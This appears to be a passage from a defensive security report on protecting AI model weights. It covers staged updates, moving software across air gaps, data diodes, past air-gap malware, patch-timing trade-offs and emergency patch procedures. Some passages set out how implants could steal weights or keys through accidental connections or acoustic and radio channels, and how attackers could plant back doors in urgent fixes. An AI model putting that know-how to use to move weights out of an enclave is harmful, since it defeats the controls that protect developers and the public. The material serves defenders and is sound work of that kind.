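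An exclusion also doesn't cover new nodes. If a node fails during a training run and GKE automatically creates another, the replacement may have a later version than the rest. This could break a synchronous job or give untested software access to the weights. The operator can avoid this by keeping spare nodes ready on the approved version and turning off automatic node creation.

Host updates are the hardest to stage. For most machine types, Google moves a running virtual machine to another physical server while it works on the first, usually with little or no interruption, so the customer may not notice that the underlying software has changed. A maintenance notice, if the customer gets one, helps engineers save a checkpoint in time but doesn't let them test the new hypervisor.

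Any further delay has to be negotiated in a contract. A large AI company could ask for advance notice of each host update, the digests of the new files, and a place near the end of the provider's own rollout. A provider has good reason to refuse when other customers share the same servers, because an unpatched hypervisor would put them at risk too. It has much less reason to refuse when the servers are reserved for one customer, as RAND requires for weights at SL3 and above. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its SL4 rules for isolating weights, but that a more specialised service might.

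## Carrying updates across an air gap

An air-gapped cluster, like the one in the SL5 draft, has no connection to the outside world, so vendors cannot push updates to it. New software arrives only when somebody brings it in, which lets the operator check everything at a single point. But as Sonatype points out, an air gap controls only how software gets in, not what it contains.

### One transfer, step by step

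Staff can bring an update, such as a new accelerator driver, into an air-gapped cluster by hand, a method engineers call "sneaker net". The US Department of Homeland Security's *Recommended Practice* (2018), a guide to updating antivirus software in industrial plants, describes the basic steps. Staff download the update, check it, write it to clean media and carry it in. The department considers this more laborious than automatic updating but not prohibitively slow. The table adapts the method to a cluster that holds model weights.

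| Step | What it guards against | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download the driver on a machine used for nothing else | Malware caught from email or web browsing | Someone who controls the vendor's download site |
| 2. Compare its digest with one obtained by a second route | A file replaced on the site or on the way from it | Someone inside the vendor's build system, or in control of both routes |
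| 3. Scan it | Known malware | Anyone who tests new malware against the same scanners |
| 4. Write it to a single-use disc, or send it through a one-way link | Stolen data leaving by the same path | An insider who carries out another device |
| 5. Check the digest again inside | Changes made during writing or carrying | Someone who controls the checking machine |
| 6. Have two people approve it | One bribed, careless or impersonated employee | Two colluding employees, or someone in control of both accounts |
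| 7. Publish it to the inner mirror | Installation of files that skipped the other steps | Someone with the mirror's signing key |

The Department of Homeland Security warns that an intruder could replace both the file and the digest on the vendor's download page, so that digest is not enough for the second step. A colleague could download the driver again from a different network, or ask the vendor's support staff to read the digest over the telephone.

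The digests also have to reach the inside safely. If they travel on the same disc as the driver, anyone who controls the machine that writes the disc can change both. A safer method is to have a reviewer sign the list of digests on another machine and to keep the reviewer's public key on the checking machine inside. For a small transfer, carrying the digests on paper is enough, and a single 64-character digest can cover a list of thousands of files.

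Government scanning rules are poorly suited to software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require staff to scan everything they manually import for malicious and "active" content, and to quarantine anything that fails until it is reviewed. Active content is anything that can run, such as a macro in a spreadsheet. A filter can remove a spreadsheet's macros or convert the file to a simpler format, but a driver is entirely active content, and changing even one bit of it invalidates the vendor's signature. Software therefore needs a separate import route that admits only files whose digests are on the approved list.

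The scanner is also a target, because it opens files that nobody has yet judged safe. The British NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), written for organisations whose attackers can find or buy exploits for previously unknown flaws, says that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate the risk. An operator can keep a compromised scanner away from the weights by running it outside the protected network, and can limit how long a compromise lasts by reinstalling the scanner after each batch.

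New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), requires a strictly limited list of people who may approve transfers to classified systems. Two approvers should each compute the digest independently and know who asked for the update and why, since a second approver who only clicks a button beside a file name adds little. The Australian Signals Directorate wants logs to record who authorised each transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. Staff must check part of the log every month, or all of it for systems classified SECRET or TOP SECRET. These checks may reveal an employee who imports more than the job requires.

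### Discs, USB sticks and diodes

A USB stick is a poor choice for the fourth step because it can carry data in both directions. Malware inside the cluster can write stolen keys to the stick, which someone may then take back to a connected computer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) strongly encourage write-once media, such as a non-rewritable compact disc that the user has finalised so that a drive cannot add to it.

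If an organisation uses rewritable media instead, it needs a way to make the media read-only on the receiving side, such as a hardware write-blocker. Write-blockers can fail or be compromised, so the guidelines also require staff to wipe the media after every transfer. Staff must also wipe new media before first use, in case it arrives with malware. Wiping a USB stick is unreliable because its controller spreads data over many memory blocks and may leave some untouched. The Australian rules require at least two complete overwrites, and even then a stick used for SECRET data stays classified SECRET. An AI company could sensibly follow the same principle and never plug a stick into an ordinary computer once it has been connected to the weight network.

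A data diode, a network link that can physically pass data in only one direction, removes the need to carry updates by hand. A typical design has a light transmitter on the outside, a receiver on the inside and one optical fibre between them. The inner side has no transmitter, so no software fault there can make it send anything back through the fibre. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), diodes make it harder for an attacker to break in and then take data out by the same path. For SECRET and TOP SECRET networks, diodes must pass a "high assurance" evaluation.

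Ordinary download protocols don't work over a diode, because they need the receiver to confirm what has arrived. A program on the outside has to receive the file normally and then transmit it as a one-way stream, and a program on the inside has to reassemble it. If a packet is lost, the inner program cannot ask for it again. Suppose a file needs *N* packets and each has a chance *e* of getting lost. If losses are independent, the whole file arrives intact with a probability of about

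e^(−*Ne*)

A 20-gigabyte container image needs about 14 million packets of 1,400 bytes. If one packet in 10 million is lost, the image arrives intact only 24% of the time. Sending every packet twice cuts the chance of failure to about one in seven million. Real losses often come in bursts, so designers also space the copies apart or add error-correcting codes.

The choice between discs and a diode depends largely on how much data has to cross. In the table, the driver size is an assumption, and 20 gigabytes is the largest image Iron Bank allows. The last column assumes the diode sends everything twice.

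| What has to cross | Size | 4.7 GB DVDs | 100 GB write-once Blu-ray discs | Diode at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | 0.5 GB | 1 | 1 | 8 seconds |
| One large container image | 20 GB | 5 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 such images | 20 TB | 4,256 | 200 | 3.7 days |

Discs are practical for a driver or a few images, but filling a new mirror requires a data diode, or hard drives that go in and never come out. Later transfers can be much smaller because images share layers, and staff only need to send the layers that have changed.

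### Expiry dates, revoked certificates and missing packages

Some security checks fail on an isolated network because they depend on a live connection. For example, package indexes and The Update Framework's metadata often have expiry dates. If an operator transfers updates every *c* days and an index reaches the inner mirror *t* days after the vendor signs it, the index will be *c* + *t* days old just before the next one arrives. With weekly transfers and two days of checks, an index must stay valid for at least nine days, and a timestamp that lasts one day would expire before it arrived.

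Turning off the expiry check would stop the errors, but it would also let an intruder on the inner mirror withhold security fixes indefinitely. A better solution is to check the vendor's dates and signatures on the connected side, then have the inner mirror's administrators sign a new index that stays valid for slightly longer than the gap between transfers. The cluster also needs a clock that attackers can't easily change, since turning it back would make expired indexes valid again.

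Certificates cause a similar problem. When a vendor loses control of a signing key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it. Connected computers can check for this online, but isolated ones can't, so some programs refuse the file and others accept it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, installed drivers with valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company whose key the attackers had apparently stolen. The issuer revoked the certificate in July 2010, but an isolated computer would have kept accepting it. Operators can check for revocation outside on the day of the transfer and carry in the issuers' signed revocation lists. These lists expire too, so staff must keep replacing them.

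Incomplete sets of files are a more ordinary nuisance. If an engineer carries in a new version of PyTorch but forgets one transitive dependency, the installation fails and somebody has to repeat the whole procedure for one small package. With a complete lockfile, pip can collect the full set outside and install it inside without looking for anything online:

```
pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -d bundle -r requirements.txt
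pip install --require-hashes --no-index --find-links bundle -r requirements.txt
```

By default, the first command fetches packages for the type of machine it runs on, so a laptop with a different processor or Python version from the cluster's will download the wrong files. Engineers can catch this by first running the second command on a disconnected test machine that matches the cluster.

Vulnerability data also has to cross the gap, because someone may discover a critical flaw in a package a month after it was carried in. Sonatype, which sells a product for this purpose, recommends carrying in signed vulnerability data on a regular schedule and comparing it with a list of every component inside. This can also reduce the number of transfers. In one of Sonatype's examples, the most serious finding was a critical flaw in an old encryption library that the developers used only for tests and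 never shipped. Recording that fact made an urgent replacement unnecessary.

### Malware that has crossed air gaps

Attackers have been getting malware into isolated networks for about two decades, mostly on USB drives. Usually, malware on a connected computer hides a copy of itself on a USB drive when someone inserts one. When the drive is plugged into an isolated computer, the copy runs, collects files and saves them to the drive. The malware sends those files out when the drive returns to a connected computer.

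Agent.btz infected the US Department of Defense in 2008 and led to the creation of US Cyber Command. RAND traces it to a USB device found in a car park on a military base in the Middle East. Stuxnet used at least four previously unknown flaws. According to a 2019 news report that RAND cites, a mechanic allegedly carried Stuxnet in and plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's machine. Such an insider can bypass the intake procedure, so operators should disable the USB ports on cluster machines and let only the intake station read outside media.

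In 2021 the security company ESET published a study of 17 toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), a talk on the study, defines such a toolkit as malware that gives an attacker a hidden, offline way to communicate with an isolated system. All 17 used USB drives to carry data in and out, the researchers told The Hacker News (2021). SecurityWeek adds that all 17 attacked only Windows and that four came to light in 2020.

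At least 75% of the 17 malware frameworks studied used malicious shortcut files or Windows' AutoRun feature, according to the Spanish-language Masterhacks' *Investigadores detallan 17 frameworks maliciosos utilizados para atacar redes*. RAND's summary of the study says that almost half exploited a software flaw to run as soon as someone inserted the drive, and almost half let the attackers send commands as well as collect data. Many operated for years before anyone noticed. USBStealer dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014, according to SecurityWeek.

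A cluster that runs Linux would have been safe from these tools, but an attacker who wanted model weights would write new ones. ESET's definition of the group also excludes malware that never communicates with its operators, so the study's finding that all 17 were built for some form of espionage is weak evidence that sabotage is rare.

Attacks of this kind have continued. In 2024 ESET reported that the GoldenJackal group had stolen sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. Its tools also arrived on USB drives. Yet such drives are still commonly used in isolated industrial networks, for example to update firmware, according to NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025).

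### Infected media and poisoned updates

In most of these cases, the malware travelled on the media alongside the files people meant to bring in, but malware can also be part of the update itself. According to the Department of Homeland Security, in the ZombieZero campaign of 2014 a Chinese company put malware on handheld scanners and in their updates. A customer who downloaded such an update on a clean machine and carried it on a new disc would still have brought the malware in.

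| Control | Malware hidden on a USB stick | Malware inside a vendor's update |
|---|---|---|
| New or freshly wiped media | Removes most of it | No effect |
| AutoRun turned off | Stops some of it from starting | No effect, because an administrator runs the installer |
| Comparison with the approved list of digests | Reveals any extra file | No effect, because the poisoned file is on the list |
| Scanning | Finds known malware | Rarely finds code written for one target |
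| Write-once disc or diode | Stops data from returning the same way | Stops data from returning the same way |

Careful handling of removable media would probably stop most of the 17 sets of attack tools ESET studied. It would not have kept out the compromised Orion update, though a lack of internet access protected some customers who installed it. That protection depends on how completely the network stays isolated.

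### Three hundred accidental connections a year

Many of the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests to see whether data can get from the isolated side to the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year. This is one person's estimate, and it could refer to a single network or to many together. If it refers to one network, there is an accidental connection every 29 hours on average. If the connections come at random, the chance of at least one within *d* days is

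1 − e^(−300*d*/365),

which is 56% for one day and 99.7% for a week.

An implant can use such a connection only if the connection reaches the machine it is on. Even if only one in a hundred did, there would be an average of three usable connections a year, and a 95% chance of at least one. Malware that tries to call home every few minutes is therefore likely to succeed eventually, and a spy who has spent years getting into a vendor's build system may well be willing to wait.

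In ten minutes at one gigabit per second, the implant could send 75 gigabytes. It would need 14 such connections to steal a terabyte of weights, and far more if the weight enclave had a bandwidth cap, but one would be enough for an encryption key. Operators should run the same tests as the classified networks from every machine and treat each success as an emergency.

RAND warns that attackers might also disrupt an important service in the hope that staff, hurrying to repair it, will connect debugging equipment to the isolated network. A poisoned driver would suit this attack, because if it crashed servers at random, the operator might well bring in the vendor's engineer with a laptop.

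Some legitimate traffic also has to leave, such as the crash logs engineers send to vendors, and malware could hide a key in one of these logs. The Australian Signals Directorate requires an authorised person or system to review and digitally sign anything that leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. It also requires connections between such networks to have separate inward and outward paths, each with independent security checks. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media if they exceed the bandwidth cap, which creates another way out. Those drives are big enough for a full copy of the weights, so they should never share a reader with the discs that bring in updates.

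Researchers have also shown that malware can send data without a network, using ultrasound from a computer's internal speaker or radio signals from its cables and memory. These channels are slow and need a receiver nearby. At an assumed 100 bits per second, sending a terabyte would take about 2,500 years, but a 256-bit key would take less than three seconds.

### Sabotage through a one-way link

Even a perfect diode protects against only one of the two main threats. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* distinguishes between using diodes to protect secrets and to protect equipment from attack. These uses generally need diodes that point in opposite directions. A power station can send its readings out through a diode and let nothing in, which makes remote sabotage very difficult. A cluster that imports updates has its diode pointing inwards, which keeps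 the weights from leaving by that path but lets in whatever code the vendor's file contains.

A saboteur doesn't need a reply from inside the cluster, and can send new instructions in a later release. For example, malware in a numerical library could check the data files of each new version for a certain pattern and change its behaviour accordingly. The attackers would not know for certain whether the attack had worked, but they might learn enough from public signs, such as a model that comes out late or performs worse than expected.

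Thiergart and colleagues include sabotage among the threats the SL5 draft addresses, but they make a building's physical requirements depend on whether its operator worries about sabotage as well as theft. An operator that worries about both cannot rely on the direction of the link. It has to find malicious code through review or a matched rebuild before approving the update, or notice the damage afterwards, for example by comparing short training runs on the old and new versions.

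## Patch latency and emergency exceptions

Patch latency is the time from the release of a security fix until the operator installs it. With a seven-day cooldown followed by an 18-day rollout, the last machine in a cluster gets a new version 25 days after its release. Review, rebuilding and transfer across an air gap add more time. Until a machine gets the fix, it keeps running with the flaw. The risk depends on how soon attackers exploit the flaw and whether they can reach it. When the normal wait is too dangerous, the operator needs an emergency exception, a defined procedure for installing an urgent fix faster.

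### From disclosure to exploitation

Guo and Tomlinson report that the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018", but they give no unit. Their source is Zero Day Clock, a website that Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* credits to Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. The table takes its figures from ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, as audited in May 2026, and groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw.

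| Year | Exploited flaws | Median time to exploitation | Mean, without the extremes | Exploited by the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 830 days | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 304 days | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 127 days | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 21 days | 54% |
| 2026 (part) | 44 | 0 days | 2.4 days | 68% |

Guo and Tomlinson probably meant a factor of 1,000. The missing unit cannot be days, because the mean started at only 830 days. The May figures give a factor of about 350. A factor of 1,000 would need a 2026 mean of about 20 hours, and the site's figure may well have passed through that value before Guo and Tomlinson's draft came out in late July. Gerlach (2026) reports in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* that the figure was minus 23 hours by August.

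The real speed-up is probably much smaller. Few people recorded exploitation systematically in 2018, and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, one of the site's main sources, only opened in November 2021. If attackers exploited a 2018 flaw within a week but its first dated record was its KEV entry, the site would count it as taking about three years or more. The site fills some of these gaps with the dates when exploit code appeared. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) objects that this confuses the appearance of exploit code with actual exploitation, and that a CVE's publication date is often not the date of disclosure. The site counted 320 zero-days (flaws exploited before or at disclosure) for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database that the blog's author works on, had 89.

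The newest figures have the opposite problem. They leave out the slow cases, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 enters the data only once attackers have exploited it. This can make the average negative, although Gerlach, who accepts that the slow cases are missing, argues that it cannot. Suppose attackers exploit six flaws ten days before disclosure and four others 100 days after it. The true average is plus 34 days, but an average calculated a month after disclosure would include only the first six flaws and come out at minus ten days.

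All these figures also leave out the roughly 98.5% of flaws with no known exploitation. The time from patch to exploitation is more useful to an operator deciding how long to wait. Gerlach cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of already disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These must be shares of exploited flaws, since so few flaws are exploited at all. On that reading, a seven-day wait exposes the operator to fewer than a third of the attacks that begin after a patch, although any one of them could be serious.

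The operator's vendor may also be late. A flawed library can be part of a larger component, which is part of the product the operator buys, and each supplier has to issue its own update. In an example from Agilicus' *Time To Exploit Approaches Zero*, three suppliers take 20, five and three days, which leaves the customer one day to patch before attacks begin. Ready-made container images for AI software have the same problem.

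### Flaws found by AI

AI models have made it easier to find flaws and to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. On this combined measure, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

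Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their own code. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

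An operator has to deal with the extra flaws regardless of which model found them. Gerlach describes a project in which Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft used groups of AI agents to search Windows kernel drivers from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and others. They found more than 100 exploitable flaws in 30 days, at about $4 each. AI clusters mostly run Linux, but the method isn't specific to Windows. In another project, Sean Heelan spent $50 to generate more than 40 working exploits for a single flaw.

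Each flaw that a vendor finds and fixes leaves one fewer for spies to use in the long run. But in the short run, publishing the fix also helps attackers find the flaw, and models that write exploits well shorten the time they need to use it. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, operators would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### RAND's deadlines

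For production systems, RAND recommends installing updates within two weeks of release at SL1, or within a month in hard cases. It allows 21 days for security updates at SL2 and seven days for critical ones at SL3. The 21-day limit is longer than the usual two weeks at SL1, so it presumably shortens only the month allowed for hard cases.

A seven-day cooldown uses up the whole SL3 deadline before anybody has tested the fix. The cooldown and the 18-day rollout together exceed all of these limits except the one-month one. An operator can meet the shorter limits only by treating security fixes differently from other updates, as Dependabot does by exempting them from its cooldown. RAND's 24-hour approval delay at SL4 fits within seven days.

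### US federal deadlines

In June 2026, CISA issued a binding directive, BOD 26-04, that changed the patch deadlines for US civilian agencies. The old directive gave agencies 14 days to fix each recent flaw in the KEV catalogue. *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The table is based on the summary in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

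| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, and a check for signs of a break-in | In the catalogue and giving total control, on any machine |
| 3 days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as an automatable attack that gives total control of an exposed machine |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and some serious ones outside it |
| 60 days | Lower risks, such as an automatable attack that gives partial control of an unexposed machine |
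| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

These are calendar days (InfusionPoints, *CISA BOD 26-04*). Agencies must meet the deadlines by 7 December 2026. CISA can also demand faster action. On Tuesday 27 October it gave agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in the web programming language PHP that attackers were already exploiting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

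The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the directive does not cover flaws without a patch. Current practice supports the first criticism. According to Verizon figures that Tenable cites, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. But the strictest deadlines should rarely apply. When CISA tried the rules at one large agency, only 1% of cases needed a fix within three days, and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

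The directive doesn't bind AI companies or apply to national security systems, though CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation. It would be a useful starting point for a cluster if it treated air-gapped servers separately from ordinary office machines. The directive counts a machine as exposed only if outsiders can reach it through an internet address, so an air-gapped training server and an office laptop are both unexposed. Both get three days to patch a flaw that is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control. The laptop needs that deadline much more than the server does, because it opens email and web pages from strangers.

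### Studies of patch timing

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Steve Beattie and colleagues compared the chance that a new patch would be faulty, which falls as other people try it, with the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw, which rises over time. Using data on past patches, they estimated that the best times to install were about 10 and 30 days after release. Their method still works, but the exact numbers no longer apply because attackers are faster now and the study considered accidental faults rather than poisoned releases.

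The best evidence on state-linked attackers comes from Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*. They read more than 500 reports and recorded about 350 campaigns between 2008 and early 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that often work for states. They then worked out which versions of five common Windows programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, a company would have had each month under various update policies. They counted a campaign as potentially successful if it exploited a version the company still had.

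| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Install every update at once | 14–33% of campaigns could still succeed |
| Install every update after one month | Odds of compromise 4.9 times as high |
| Install every update after three months | Odds 9.1 times as high |
| Install only updates that fix publicly known flaws | 12% as many updates, with no significant change in the odds compared with installing them all |

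Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a company that updates immediately has a 14% chance of compromise, one with odds 4.9 times as high has a chance of about 44%, and one with odds 9.1 times as high has a chance of about 60%. So a month's delay greatly increased the risk of compromise for an ordinary company, even against spies. Most of the campaigns that exploited flaws used publicly known ones.

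Di Tizio and colleagues' most useful finding for a cluster is that companies that skipped updates without security fixes were about as safe as companies that installed every update after the same testing delay. They did not study poisoned releases, but skipping 88% of updates should help against those too. If poisoned releases were spread evenly among updates and each affected only one version, the operator would avoid 88% of them. The benefit would be smaller for a back door that stays in several versions in a row, as Orion's did.

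The added risk from delaying patches probably does not carry over to an isolated cluster. Of the campaigns that exploited a flaw, 122 used spear phishing (tailored messages to chosen victims), 34 used malicious websites, seven attacked internet-facing programs and one used removable media. A machine in a weight enclave has no email or web browser, so most of these attacks could not reach it directly. Only five campaigns used a compromised supply chain. That suggests unpatched flaws were a much bigger danger to ordinary companies than poisoned updates, but the data end before the Orion attack, and poisoned updates are harder to discover.

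The study also doesn't cover delays of a few days, because most of its sources gave only the month of an attack or an update. It therefore barely distinguishes a company that patches overnight from one that takes a week.

### The trade-off as a formula

An operator can put both risks into one estimate. Let *d* be the number of days it waits before installing a release. Its expected loss per year is then

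L(d) = a·S(d)·Cp + b·r·F(d)·Cv.

The first term is the loss from poisoned releases, and the second is the loss from known flaws. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Poisoned releases per year that the cluster would install if it never waited | 0.2, or one every five years |
| S(d) | Share of them still undetected after *d* days | 24% after one day, 17% after seven, 10% after 30, as in the npm census |
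| *b* | Serious flaws fixed per year in the cluster's software | 100 |
| *r* | Chance that an attacker can reach a given flaw | 10% if connected, 0.1% if isolated |
| F(d) | Chance that attackers exploit a given flaw within *d* days of its fix | 0.6%, 1.45% and 2.8% |
| Cp, Cv | Loss from a poisoned release and from an exploited flaw | 100 units each |

The values for F(d) assume that attackers ever exploit one serious flaw in 20 and follow Google's timing when they do. With no wait, S is 1 and F is 0. For a connected cluster that waits one day,

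L(1) = 0.2 × 0.24 × 100 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.006 × 100 = 4.8 + 6 = 10.8.

The patient attacker in the next table is the spy from the earlier detection model, whose malicious code is active on only ten machines. In the last column, the same attacker can also write an exploit for every serious flaw instead of one in 20.

| Wait | Connected | Isolated | Isolated, patient attacker | Isolated, patient attacker with an exploit for every flaw |
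|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 day | 10.8 | 4.9 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| 7 days | 17.9 | 3.5 | 20.0 | 22.8 |
| 30 days | 30.0 | 2.3 | 19.7 | 25.0 |

Of these four choices, the connected cluster does best with one day and the isolated cluster with 30. The difference comes from *r*. At these values, a week is better than a day only if attackers can reach fewer than about 1.6% of the flaws. If the number of serious flaws rose by 262%, as it did in Epoch AI's sample in May, that threshold would fall to about 0.5%. More AI-found flaws therefore shorten the best wait, but a well-isolated cluster can still wait a long time.

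Waiting alone hardly changes the loss from the patient attacker, and it increases the loss if that attacker can exploit every flaw. The operator has to use the time to examine the release. If a review catches half of the poisoned releases that outsiders miss, the loss in the last column would fall to 12.8 with a seven-day wait, compared with 15.3 with a 30-day wait. A quick review is better than an equally good slow one, so hiring more reviewers can help more than extending the cooldown.

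These numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on some of them. For example, an isolated cluster may lose less from a poisoned release because isolation makes it harder for malicious code to send the weights out. If that cut Cp to ten units, its loss would be 0.54 with a one-day wait and 0.48 with a 30-day wait, so the longer wait would bring almost no benefit. An operator should try several values to see whether the decision changes.

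The formula also applies the same wait to every release, but an operator can vary it. If a release contains no security fix, the second term is zero and waiting only delays new features. The operator can therefore hold ordinary updates for months and reserve the short wait for fixes to flaws that attackers can reach.

### An emergency exception, step by step

Suppose a chip maker announces a driver flaw that lets any program running on its accelerators take over the whole server, and releases a fixed driver the same day. An operator with a procedure already written could handle the fix like this.

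1. **Trigger.** Someone outside the vendor confirms that the flaw is real, for example through a KEV listing or by reproducing the attack on a test machine. The written procedure defines which flaws qualify, such as those that give total control, so nobody has to settle this under pressure.

2. **Reachability check.** Engineers list the machines with the flawed driver and work out who can send input to it. On servers where researchers and AI agents run their own code, many people and programs can. In a weight enclave, where only approved programs run, an attacker would first have to compromise one of those. If nobody can reach the flaw, the fix goes through the normal process.

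3. **Temporary mitigation.** The operator blocks the attack without installing anything, by turning off the vulnerable feature, closing a network port or stopping untrusted jobs on the affected machines. This lowers *r* and buys time. In the example above, cutting *r* from 10% to 1% on the connected cluster makes a week's wait slightly better than a day's, with losses of 4.9 and 5.4.

4. **Reading the fix on its own.** For open-source software, engineers can apply just the repair to the version they already run and read every changed line. A repair of 20 lines takes minutes to read, while a full release may contain thousands of unrelated changes. With a closed driver, the operator can ask the vendor for a build that differs from the approved one only in the repair, then compare the compiled files. If the vendor refuses, the operator has to weigh a mostly unread release against staying on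 the mitigation for longer.

5. **Approval by two people.** The usual two-person rule applies, and the approvers also check the evidence from the earlier steps.

6. **A small first group.** The fix goes to test machines without weights, then to the machines most exposed to the flaw, and only then to the rest. Hours replace the usual days, which is still enough to catch an update that crashes most machines.

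7. **Full review afterwards.** The operator puts the release through the checks it skipped and sets a date for finishing them. If nobody has finished by then, the machines go back to the old version with the mitigation in place, provided that an anti-rollback counter doesn't prevent this.

If attackers were using the flaw before the fix came out, they may already be inside when the patch is applied. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases gives staff two hours from a KEV listing to work out what is affected. They then save the contents of the machines' memory, which switching off would destroy, and apply the patch within 24 hours. Within 72 hours, they report on whether anyone broke in. A cluster could follow the same order, but a memory image from a machine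 that holds weights may contain those weights, so investigators have to keep it inside the enclave.

The procedure can fit into three days, even with RAND's 24-hour delay before approval. Transferring one driver across an air gap is quick if the staff and equipment are ready. An operator should rehearse the procedure with a harmless update before a real emergency, to find problems such as only one person knowing how to use the intake station.

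### How attackers could use an emergency

An exception is attractive to attackers because it skips the wait. Let *x* be the share of updates that go through it immediately, while the rest wait *d* days. The share of poisoned releases that get in undetected is then

x + (1 − x)·S(d).

With a seven-day cooldown and S(7) = 17%, letting 10% of updates skip the wait raises the share of poisoned updates that get through from 17% to about 25%. This assumes the attacker poisons updates at random. An attacker who always labels the poisoned version as an urgent security fix would get far more through, unless another check caught them.

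The crudest way to abuse an emergency exception is to invent the emergency, for example by publishing a false advisory from a hijacked maintainer's account. An attacker could also phone the operator's staff, pose as the vendor's security team and ask them to install a file immediately. Confirming the flaw independently stops most such attempts. Staff should also call the vendor back on a number they already have, and never accept a fix from a link in the warning.

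A real emergency is harder to defend against, because the warnings about it are true. An attacker inside a vendor's build system can wait for someone to find a serious flaw and then add a back door to the fix. AI may shorten the wait, because the attacker could use it to find a real flaw in the vendor's driver. At $4 a flaw, this would cost almost nothing compared with breaking into the vendor, and the attacker could report the flaw whenever the back-doored fix was ready. The attacker might also get the flaw into the KEV catalogue by using it against an unrelated company. Confirming that a flaw is real therefore doesn't show that the fix is safe, and the operator still has to read the fix.

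Mitigation is the best protection against pressure to rush a patch. If the operator can switch off the vulnerable feature for two weeks, the emergency is mostly over and the fix can go through a proper review. Operators should therefore find out in advance which features of each driver, network card and management controller they can do without. Mitigation is harder when the flaw is in something the cluster needs constantly, such as the driver's memory management.

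The exception should also shorten only the waiting time. The operator still checks signatures and digests, scans the file, uses the normal transfer route and keeps the enclave's bandwidth cap. Weakening the approval rule to save time is especially risky, as LiteLLM found in October.

Frequent exceptions are also dangerous. If every serious flaw triggered one, 100 flaws a year would mean about two emergencies a week, and a 262% increase in flaws would mean about one a day. Reviewers would soon approve them out of habit, and the fast route would become the normal one. With the reachability check, a cluster in which attackers can reach one flaw in 1,000 would have an emergency every few years, even at the higher rate. An operator that uses the exception every month should first ask why attackers can reach so many flaws.
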